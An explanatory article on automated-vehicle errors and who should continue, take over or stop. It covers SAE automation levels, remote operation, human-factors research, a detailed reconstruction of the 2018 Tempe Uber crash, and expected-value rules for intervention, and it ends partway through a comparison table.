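# When to let an automated vehicle continue after an error

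## Who can stop an automated vehicle, and what counts as an error

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. In simpler systems, the software steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. In the most capable systems, the software does all the driving, and there may be nobody in the driving seat. All of these systems sometimes make errors, and a person or the vehicle's software must then decide whether the vehicle continues, hands the driving to a human or stops.

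A car steering itself along a motorway at 100 km/h may brake briefly and firmly with nothing in front of it. The person in the driving seat can let it continue, take the wheel, or stop it on the hard shoulder. At that speed, the car travels about 83 metres if the person takes three seconds to decide. The braking may be a quirk that will not recur for months or the first sign of a failing sensor, and the two feel the same from the driving seat. The person faces the same choice when a car hesitates at a junction, where there is more time to decide, or drifts towards the edge of its lane, where there may be less.

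### What counts as an error

An *automation error* is behaviour of an automated system that does not fit the true state of the world, whether or not anything has broken. Behaviour includes the output of a single part, so a radar that fails to detect a lorry ahead is in error even if the car has not yet moved wrongly.

Engineers often define an error more narrowly. The standards body SAE International, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines a "system failure" as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. For driver-assistance features, the definition expressly excludes momentary lapses caused by design limits. By that definition, lane-keeping software that loses track of a worn line for two seconds in a bend has not failed, even though the car drifts. Companies in California report system failures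 on the DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, which takes its title from SAE's term, so a company must first decide whether a lapse was a malfunction.

Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly limits what models of human performance can explain. The broad definition suits the present question because the person in the seat has to deal with the drift, whatever caused it. But it groups errors with quite different causes, and the cause affects whether an error is likely to recur.

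Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, divide information processing by the human and the vehicle into sensing, planning and acting. Errors can occur at any of these stages. A crash on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, China, in October 2025 began with a sensing error, when a Changan car with its driver assistance running failed to detect a semi-trailer that had broken down in the lane. The car hit the trailer, killing a family of three. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the official investigation named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes. Those causes concern the driver's part in the crash, but the failure to detect the trailer was still an automation error.

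A planning error can occur even when the software senses its surroundings correctly. For example, it may track an oncoming car accurately but turn across its path when the gap is too small. In the acting stage, the fault may be mechanical. One of SAE's examples is a malfunctioning brake caliper that pulls the car to the left during braking.

Errors can also arise when a vehicle leaves its *operational design domain*, the conditions its designers built the system for, such as certain roads, speeds or weather, unless the system detects the change and responds properly. SAE International gives the example of a motorway system that needs visible lane lines. It uses its map and the vehicle ahead to bridge a short gap in the markings, and alerts the human to take over when the lines disappear for longer. If it kept steering along a tar seam instead, that would be an automation error.

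Whether the system reports the error matters at least as much as where the error began. A report can be a warning light, an alarm, a call to a remote worker or a demand that the driver take over. A *silent error* is one that the system does not detect or does not report. "Silent" refers only to the system's signals, so braking for no reason is a silent error even though everyone in the car feels it. A report does not guarantee time to respond. In another of SAE's examples, a camera fails and the lane-keeping feature displays a message and disengages at the same moment, so the driver must steer immediately.

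### Who watches the road and who is the fallback

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. Two boundaries matter most when deciding whether a vehicle should continue or stop. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 separates systems that need a human to watch the road from those that do not. The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 concerns the *fallback*, meaning whoever must resume driving or stop the vehicle when the system fails or leaves its design conditions.

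The newest edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September, contains short descriptions of the levels, with a warning that they are not the definitions themselves. At Levels 1 and 2, a driver must supervise continually. At Level 3, a human must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4, no human has to drive to reduce risk within defined conditions, and Level 5 extends this to all conditions in which humans can drive. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer several levels. It also describes the role that the design assigns to a person, so someone who neglects to watch an engaged Level 2 system is still its driver.

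A *supervising driver* sits in the driving seat and must watch the road while the system steers and controls speed, either at Level 2 or in a test vehicle. Level 2 systems are common. In China, their penetration rate in passenger vehicles has reached 70.5 percent, according to the ministry data in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. An *automated driving system* (Levels 3 to 5) does the whole driving task within its stated conditions without a supervising driver.

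The Level 3 user, whose role is the least familiar, need not watch the road but must be ready for a *takeover request*, the system's signal that the human must resume driving. SAE International calls this a request to intervene; United Nations and British rules call it a transition demand. A *takeover* is a human resuming control from the system, whether or not the system requested it. SAE compares the user's readiness to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can do without watching the alarm. SAE says the system continues to drive for "at least several seconds" after the request, but does not specify how many.

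Some faults require a Level 3 user to respond even if the system has not issued a request to take over. If a tyre bursts, the user should feel the car pull and take over. If the glass falls out of a wing mirror, SAE does not expect the user to notice, since the loss does not affect the system's driving. A perception error that gives no outward sign is much harder to deal with, because at Level 3 and above the system monitors its own performance. If it misses the error, no one in the vehicle is responsible for catching it, though a user who happens to look up may still do so.

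### The deciders

*Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) describes error management as detecting, understanding and correcting errors. A supervising driver does all three alone. At Level 3, the system does most of the detecting and the user does the rest. A driverless vehicle can share the work with a person over a radio link, commonly in one of two arrangements.

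*Remote assistance* is information or advice that a distant human gives a vehicle while it continues to drive itself. In SAE's example, a vehicle stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed, but the software still does the driving. In *remote driving*, a distant human steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle.

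How much time remote assistance and remote driving each allow is partly in dispute. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that remote assistance works only once the vehicle has stopped, possibly in traffic, whereas a remote driver can take over while the vehicle is moving, before it reaches a difficult stretch. Hans works for Vay, a company that provides remote driving, and SAE's definition of remote assistance does not require the vehicle to stop. Hans and Walter do acknowledge that remote assistance needs less bandwidth and tolerates more delay, because nobody is steering over the link.

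| Decider | Information | Time | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Direct view of the road; the system's displays and warnings | No guaranteed warning; after a silent error, only what the hazard leaves | Steering wheel and pedals throughout |
| Level 3 user | Takeover requests and obvious faults; may not be looking at the road | At least several seconds after a request; no set time after a fault such as a burst tyre | Steering wheel and pedals, once the user takes over |
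| Passenger | A view through the windows; little of what the software has detected | What the hazard leaves, with no duty to act | None by role; some vehicles let a person in the driving seat resume driving |
| Remote assistant | Camera images and other data from the vehicle | Often a stopped vehicle, with pressure from the traffic around it | Advice, such as a new path, the identity of an object or an instruction to proceed |
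| Remote driver | Camera images that arrive with a delay | Real time, while the vehicle moves | Steering, brakes, accelerator and gears, as long as the link holds |
| Vehicle's software | Sensor data and checks on its own condition | Continuous, but no response to an error it fails to detect | Steering and speed at Level 2; all driving controls at Levels 3 to 5 |

The controls in the table do not always pass from one decider to another at the same speed. *Level of Driving Automation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reproduces SAE's division of roles, in which a Level 3 system disengages at once when the driver asks, but only after "an appropriate time" when the system itself has made the request. At Levels 4 and 5, designers may prevent the person in the driving seat from taking over at all, which SAE accepts as a way to reduce crash risk. That person may then see an error and be unable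 to correct it.

A remote worker may also simply order a vehicle to stop, release it to continue, or switch off its automation, none of which fits either definition well. Shi and colleagues call this "remote intervention", a term from earlier work by Wolf. The worker faces the same choice as in the motorway example, but without the feel of the car or a direct view of the road. Training for remote staff is only now becoming standardised. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026), an industry group, published voluntary guidance on the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants.

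### What it means to stop

A *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state that an automated driving system brings the vehicle to when the trip cannot or should not continue. SAE also uses the term when a human stops the vehicle. At Level 3 the user decides whether such a stop is necessary, but at Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to make the stop without human help. Depending on the fault and the place, the vehicle may stop in its current lane, move to the hard shoulder or drive back to the depot.

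A "minimal risk" manoeuvre is not necessarily low-risk. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) distinguish the minimal risk condition from the manoeuvre that leads to it, and point out that a vehicle can come to a stop in a dangerous way. In their example, a vehicle reaches roadworks outside its design conditions and continues under a remote operator's guidance. If the connection then degrades, the operator cannot control the vehicle properly, and the vehicle's own system was not designed for that place. Hard braking could cause a rear-end collision. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following. They varied the braking force and the follower's reaction time, and concluded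 that, under their assumptions, this response can be unsafe.

SAE uses a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for a controlled stop in the vehicle's path after a Level 3 user has failed to respond for a prolonged period, or after a failure severe enough to disable the automated driving system. SAE attributes this stop to the vehicle, not the driving system. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) finds this distinction tricky in theory and in practice because it is unclear, for instance, whether a brake actuator is part of the driving system. The distinction makes no difference to the traffic behind. A Level 3 car with a sleeping user may stop in a live lane without having reached what SAE calls a minimal risk condition.

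### Two ways of being wrong

Stopping has its own risks, so whoever decides whether to intervene can err either way. A *needless intervention* is a takeover or stop when the system would have handled the situation, and a *missed intervention* is letting the system continue when it would not have. A missed intervention can do far more harm, though a needless stop in fast traffic may also injure someone.

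Both software and humans can make needless stops and miss necessary interventions. If the software halts the vehicle for an empty bag, that is a needless stop. If the object were a concrete block and a human remote assistant mistook it for a bag, the assistant's instruction to proceed would be a missed intervention.

The two mistakes also leave different amounts of evidence. A missed intervention may end in a crash or near miss that investigators can examine. A needless takeover normally ends without incident, but so does a necessary one made in time. In California's disengagement reports, companies must state how often test vehicles leave automated mode because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take control for safety, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). The second category depends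 on a judgement about what the vehicle was about to do. Once the driver takes over, no one can find out whether that judgement was right unless engineers replay the event in simulation.

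## Designing for the system's errors and designing for the user's errors: the Tempe crash of 2018

Designers have long protected people from their own errors. An automatic car stays in Park until the driver presses the brake, and a computer requires confirmation before it erases a disk. These safeguards depend on the designer knowing in advance which action is wrong. When an automated vehicle misjudges the road, the designer cannot have identified the wrong action in advance, so the person in the seat often has to recognize it.

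### When the person errs

Conventional design for human error draws on categories that the cognitive scientist Donald Norman and the psychologist James Reason developed. In a *slip*, a person intends the right action but performs another, as when a driver reaches for the wipers and switches on the indicator. In a *mistake*, the person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong, as when a driver turns into a one-way street believing it runs the other way.

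Reason also distinguished *lapses*, or failures of memory such as forgetting to switch off the headlights, and *violations*, in which someone knowingly breaks a rule. *Study on Factors That Influence Human Errors*, which uses Reason's classification to study airline cabin crew, lists typical slips and lapses: doing steps in the wrong order or at the wrong time, leaving them out, or repeating them.

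Different errors need different remedies. A constraint, such as the gearbox interlock, blocks the wrong action. A confirmation prompt gives people a second chance to notice a slip, though those who see it every day tend to click through it. The prompt does little against a mistake, because someone who believes in the plan will confirm it. An undo command lets people reverse an action after seeing its result. Violations are harder to design against, and employers usually rely on supervision and discipline. *Errors and Action Monitoring* cites work by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and others for the view that changing the working environment usually reduces errors more than rewards and punishments do.

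All these remedies check the person against the machine or against a rule that its designers built into it. Prevention has limits even when the person is the one being checked. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, reported that human error contributed to 75 to 80 percent of aviation accidents and noted that most safety work had focused on preventing errors. Her thesis examined the less common approach of helping people notice an error before it does harm.

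### When the system errs

When the automation makes an error, the roles reverse and the person has to check the machine. Each of the three steps that McBride and colleagues identified is then difficult. To detect an error that produces no message, the person must compare the car's behaviour with the road. To understand it, they must infer a cause inside software they cannot see. A driver whose car brakes under a motorway sign can only guess whether the cause was the sign, low sun or a dirty camera. To correct the error, the person must steer or brake in live traffic, and they cannot undo a collision.

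A driver short of time may have to correct an error before understanding it. That is usually right, but the driver then has to decide, without knowing what went wrong, whether to switch the system back on. *Flight Deck Disturbance Management* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2007) describes a simulator experiment in which pilots had similar trouble. They often detected disturbances late, seldom diagnosed them and recovered inefficiently.

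Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of its People + AI Guidebook, sorts errors in AI products partly by who notices them. In a *context error*, the system works as intended but the user perceives an error, perhaps because nobody explained the system's behaviour. A passenger may perceive one when a car slows early for a turn the passenger does not know about. In a *failstate*, the system cannot give the right answer because of its own limits, as when SAE's motorway system reaches a stretch of road without lane lines.

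In a *background error*, the system works incorrectly and neither the user nor the system detects the error. The guidebook's example is a search engine that returns a wrong result to someone who cannot tell that it is wrong. Background errors are a subset of silent errors. Unexplained braking is a silent error but not a background error, because the people in the car feel it. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian ahead while its driver looks elsewhere is making a background error.

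In its guidebook, Google PAIR recommends a dedicated testing process to find errors that users have not noticed and so cannot report. It also warns that handing control back to the user, often the easiest response to a failure, can be dangerous. The user needs to know the situation, what to do next and how to do it, and each of those takes time in a moving car.

### Why the person is badly placed to correct rare failures

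*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, explains why people perform this role poorly. Designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These include handling abnormal situations, which is often the hardest task.

She argues that manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may control the process clumsily when a fault occurs. The fault probably requires unusual actions, so the operator then needs more skill than average. Knowledge of how the system behaves also fades, because people retrieve it easily only if they use it often.

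The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into a control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must act at once has no time to do this and decides on minimal information. A driver who looks up from a screen is in the same position, though a road is easier to understand at a glance than a chemical plant.

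Citing vigilance studies from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Automatic alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. The computer may also make decisions faster and with more information than a person can, so the person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, not check each step.

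Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Where failures develop within a few seconds, she argued that a reliable automatic response is necessary, and that the process should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also argued that a system should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and inexpensive. Neither condition fits a car neatly. Stopping does little harm in an empty side street but can be dangerous on a motorway.

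Her paper argues from other people's studies, mostly of industrial plants, where conditions change more slowly than in traffic. Ordinary drivers also get more practice than many plant operators, because they still drive manually on some trips. Later research supports her point about attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found complacency in both experts and beginners when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention, and found that simple practice did not overcome it.

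### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame. Its final report on a crash in Tempe, Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs a background error almost to the tenth of a second. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with a driving system it was developing. Uber intended the system to drive by itself along mapped routes, but during testing the company relied on a supervising driver, the "operator", to intervene in an emergency.

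At 9:58 p.m. the car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 72 km/h (45 mph), the speed limit. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the central reservation on the car's left, where there was no crossing. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then relied mainly on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to classify her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | System's response |
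|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
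| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round it to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency; suppresses action for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The system's sensors detected her for the whole period, but the software failed to classify her correctly and predict her path. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it lost the series of positions that would have shown her crossing the road. It also assigned goals by type, so it expected a bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. It did not give pedestrians away from a crosswalk a goal of crossing. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as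 one.

At 1.5 seconds, for example, the software predicted that the object would stay still, so it planned to pass on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three-tenths of a second later, that plan was no longer possible.

The car then took no new action for one second because Uber had designed it to wait in an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. The system suppressed braking during that second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. The design reduced needless interventions by the software but caused it to miss more necessary ones, and relied on the operator to step in when it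 did.

The system did not alert the operator when the one-second suppression began. After that second, it would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, but would not brake hard to reduce the severity of the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h (39 mph), and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The pedestrian died at the scene.

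### What the operator could see and do

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Camera footage showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar first detected the pedestrian, and looked up about one second before the impact. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's records contradicted this.

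An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity, according to the NTSB. The pedestrian was in plain view under street lighting, and such a driver would have had two to four seconds to begin responding. Seeing a person in the road and a car that was not slowing for her would have been enough for the driver to correct the error without understanding it.

The operator had little help in understanding what the software was doing. While the car moved, the tablet displayed its route and movement, and the NTSB describes no display of the software's changing classifications. Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified an object, so they would have little time to act.

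About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. She switched the system back on after another ten seconds. This was one event under different conditions, but it suggests that she could respond to a clear signal when she had a few seconds. Before the crash, the system gave her no signal until it was too late to avoid hitting the pedestrian.

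Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance does not fully explain this crash. The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes, but the operator had begun streaming before it left the garage, so her attention did not simply fade during a dull task. Her phone use broke company policy, which makes it a violation in Reason's terms. The NTSB nevertheless called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Many trouble-free trips may well have made the violation feel safe, although the evidence cannot establish what she believed.

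### Which safeguards could have changed the outcome

The test car already had conventional protections against the operator's errors. To prevent accidental activation, the operator had to pull up a red knob and then press a silver button behind it to engage the system. The system would not engage outside a mapped route. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only reports that needed one or two touches, so that it would not distract her for long. None of these protections could have helped once the software misclassified a pedestrian, because they checked the operator's actions against rules she was not breaking.

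A confirmation prompt would have been no better. The one-second suppression already resembled one, since it delayed a drastic action until someone or something had verified it, but the operator received no prompt. At that speed, the car travelled nearly 20 metres during the delay. A confirmation step is useful when the action it delays could be worse than doing nothing, but in this case the danger came from waiting.

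Sounding the alert when suppression began would have given the operator only 1.2 seconds, less than half the time she took to respond to the earlier disengagement. The software began repeatedly reclassifying the object more than five seconds before impact, a sign that it had not reliably identified it. The system could have slowed the car or warned the operator on that basis. Nobody has published how often harmless objects produced the same pattern, so it is unknown how much needless braking and how many needless alarms this would have caused.

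Removing the suppression would not have been enough to stop the car in time. Braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 50 to 55 km/h. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 km/h. A slower car would also have given the pedestrian a little longer to get clear.

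The car's original equipment might have done more. Volvo had fitted the XC90 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Google PAIR calls this kind of problem a system hierarchy error, meaning that it is unclear which of several connected systems is in charge. Disabling Volvo's systems settled the conflict but removed an independent check on Uber's.

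Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems active, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and braking began 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results probably overstate how well the system would perform. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, found some support for them when it recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy. The standard car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

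Uber also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere. In the company's own simulation, the revised system began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. Uber removed the suppression and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the severity of a crash. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at up to 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at the speed of the Tempe car.

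Besides these changes to the machine, Uber made two that concerned the operator. After the crash, it restored a second person to the crew and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. About five months before the crash, Uber had replaced the two-person crew with a single operator, reasoning that a new tablet had simplified the job of recording events. The tablet did simplify that job, but the remaining operator now had to do it as well as watch the road, with no colleague to spot a hazard or object to phone use. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea to cases like this, where a design or training measure meant to reduce a problem increases it.

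The camera is a conventional safeguard because it checks whether the person follows a rule. It might have prevented this crash, though it would not have corrected the software. Uber already had cameras facing its operators before the crash, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The company had evidence of the problem, since reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy.

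### Cause, blame and the courts

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to the company's poor safety culture. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

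That order puts a human error first and the design that depended on the human second. *Errors and Action Monitoring* quotes Leveson's criticism that designers make human error inevitable and then blame the person. The criticism has force here, because Uber knew that operators used phones and still gave one person sole responsibility for catching the system's errors. But the operator's error was not inevitable, since she had a clear view and, by the investigators' estimate, enough time to react. Her inattention and Uber's design were both necessary for the crash to happen as it did.

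Prosecutors charged only the operator. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because there was no trial, no jury decided how much a supervising driver can reasonably be expected to catch.

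### The person who corrects the system also slips

Designers who plan for the automation's errors still need to plan for the user's errors. A driver who takes over in a hurry may press the accelerator instead of the brake, or steer too sharply. A remote worker may select the wrong vehicle on a screen. Someone with false expectations of the system may make a mistake rather than a slip, by calmly taking over to prevent something that would not have happened.

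In one case in Uber's records, an operator's correction caused damage. An oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control and steered away, but hit a parked car. It is unclear from the NTSB's brief account whether a better manoeuvre was available, and avoiding a head-on collision may have justified the damage.

Bainbridge noted that people setting up and monitoring automatic equipment make the same types of errors as people working manually if they do not get adequate feedback. People working manually often see the effect of an error within seconds and correct it themselves. A car should therefore make it unmistakable who is driving after a takeover. If a touch on the brake has switched the system off but the driver believes it is still steering, a clear signal could correct the error.

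Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*, observe that robots often fail to detect the errors of the people they work with. For machines that can detect them, Bainbridge recommended checking the effects of a person's actions rather than their sequence, unless the sequence matters. This leaves the person free to find an unusual solution. In a car, such a check might limit acceleration towards an obstacle, whichever pedal the driver meant to press.

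Such a check can also block a correct intervention. If the software wrongly detects an obstacle on the hard shoulder, the check could prevent the driver from steering there to avoid a lorry. A safeguard against the driver's slips therefore needs either information from outside the faulty part of the system or a way for the driver to override it with a firm, deliberate action. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking active, moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority.

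## A rule for continuing, taking over or stopping, and a test of it on drivers

Designers deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a failure face a choice similar to the one Uber and Volvo faced between two machines. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose making that choice by expected value. The designer multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the higher total. A driver can use the same method to decide when to take over.

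### Whether a person or the automation should detect the failure

The analysis requires the probability of a failure, each party's miss and false-alarm rates, and the benefits and drawbacks of correct and incorrect decisions. A miss leaves a failing system in control, and a false alarm causes a needless intervention.

Let *p* be the probability that the system is failing in a given situation, *m* the share of failures that a party misses, and *f* the share of normal situations in which it raises a false alarm. *M* is the extra cost of missing a failure rather than catching it, and *F* is the extra cost of a false alarm rather than correctly doing nothing. Each party's expected loss is then:

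loss = *p* × *m* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

The person should do the detecting if their loss is lower. If one party has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, it is the better choice whatever the other numbers are. Often, though, the person misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms. In that case, the person is the better choice only if:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* × (*f* of person − *f* of automation) / [*M* × (*m* of automation − *m* of person)]

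The table applies the formula to invented numbers, with a miss costing 200 times as much as a false alarm.

| Detector | Misses | False alarms | Loss if 1 situation in 1,000 is a failure | Loss if 1 in 10,000 is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive person | 10% | 2% | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Automatic monitor | 30% | 0.1% | 0.061 | 0.007 |
| Distracted person | 60% | 2% | 0.140 | 0.032 |

The attentive person is the better detector when more than about one situation in 2,100 is a failure (for example, one in 1,000), and the automatic monitor is better when failures are rarer (for example, one in 10,000). False alarms happen in normal situations, so as failures become rarer, the person's false alarms eventually do more harm than their extra detections prevent. Complacency also tends to move people towards the bottom row.

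The formula has to include a penalty for false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that without such a penalty, or a limit on false alarms, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. In its model, if the false-alarm rate is fixed, misses fall only when the checker has more precise evidence. For example, a checker with a 5 percent false-alarm rate misses 36 percent of errors if an error shifts the evidence by two standard deviations, but 9 percent if it shifts the evidence by three. For a driver, a display of what the car has detected might supply some of that precision.

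The formula compares one detector with another, but a driver and a monitor can also work together. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives each a sensitivity, which measures how well it distinguishes a signal from noise. Their combined sensitivity is at most the square root of the sum of the two sensitivities squared, so a driver at 1.5 and a monitor at 2 can reach at most 2.5 together.

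They may fall short of that because each affects the other's behaviour. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), people comply less with alerts when false alarms are frequent, and rely less on the absence of alerts when the system often misses problems. Making an alarm more sensitive may therefore lead drivers to ignore more real alarms. The monitor also needs to be separate from the software it checks, as Volvo's emergency braking would have been in Tempe if it had been switched on.

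The best detector can also change during a trip. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that designers should decide "who does what and when", because people tire and perform worse under time pressure. In his example, an airliner's pilots and automation exchange control of the flight path several times between take-off and landing. Leaving either one in control throughout would require automation that could handle every circumstance or pilots who flew the whole way manually.

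### When the driver should intervene

A driver whose car has just behaved oddly has to judge the chance, *q*, that the system will not cope unless they intervene. If a needed intervention brings a benefit *B* and a needless one causes a loss *C*, intervening is worthwhile when *q* × *B* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *C*, so the driver should intervene once *q* exceeds *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a needless takeover does 1 unit of harm and a needed one prevents 200. The driver should then take over whenever the probability that a takeover is needed exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5 percent. At that threshold, about 200 of every 201 takeovers would be needless and the driver would still be right to make them, so a driver who often takes over needlessly is not necessarily using the system badly.

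If the driver notices the problem late and a takeover works only one time in ten, a needed takeover saves 20 on average. Because a late takeover is less likely to help, the threshold for attempting one rises to 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, assuming a failed attempt does no additional harm.

Waiting for stronger grounds can also make a takeover less likely to work. Suppose the chance of a dangerous error is 2 percent and an immediate takeover would work nine times in ten. Acting now gains 0.02 × 180 − 0.98 × 1, or about 2.6. If the driver waits until the danger is certain, they avoid every needless takeover but succeed only one time in ten, and the gain is 0.4. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the chance of a dangerous error is below about 0.6 percent.

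In this calculation, *q* is the chance of an error that would do harm, and most errors do none. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction by splitting expected loss into the chance of a failure, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. A car that drifts slightly on an empty road has made an error, but the chance of harm may be below the driver's threshold.

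*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies this calculation to real workplace figures for a control-room operator who receives an alert that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Inspecting an empty container costs 750 shekels, and cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. After an alert, when the operator also believes the container is empty, the chance that it still holds milk is about 3 in 100,000. The expected cost is therefore almost 750 shekels for inspecting and about 0.14 for cleaning without inspecting. The operator should start cleaning even if they suspect that the alert is false, because the alert is much more reliable than their own judgement. With these costs, inspecting would be worthwhile only if the chance of remaining milk exceeded about 13 percent.

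Drivers do not appear to decide this way. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses data from a driving simulator to model takeovers as a build-up of evidence. The evidence grows with the difference between how the car follows the vehicle ahead and how the driver would follow it. The driver takes over when the total reaches a threshold. Drivers who distrust the system may start with a higher total and so take over sooner. If the model is right, a car that drives safely but keeps a shorter gap than its driver likes will prompt needless takeovers.

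### Where stopping is the better choice

Stopping may prevent more harm than a takeover, but its penalty depends on where the vehicle stops. The table below compares the options, again with invented numbers. An uncorrected error has a penalty of 200, and a takeover or stop has its own penalty whether or not it was necessary.

| Option | Cost of the action | Harm prevented | Expected cost if the chance of a dangerous error is 2% | Expected cost if it is 20% |
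|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | None | 4 | 40 |
| Takeover by a driver already watching the road | 1 | 90% | 1.4 | 5 |
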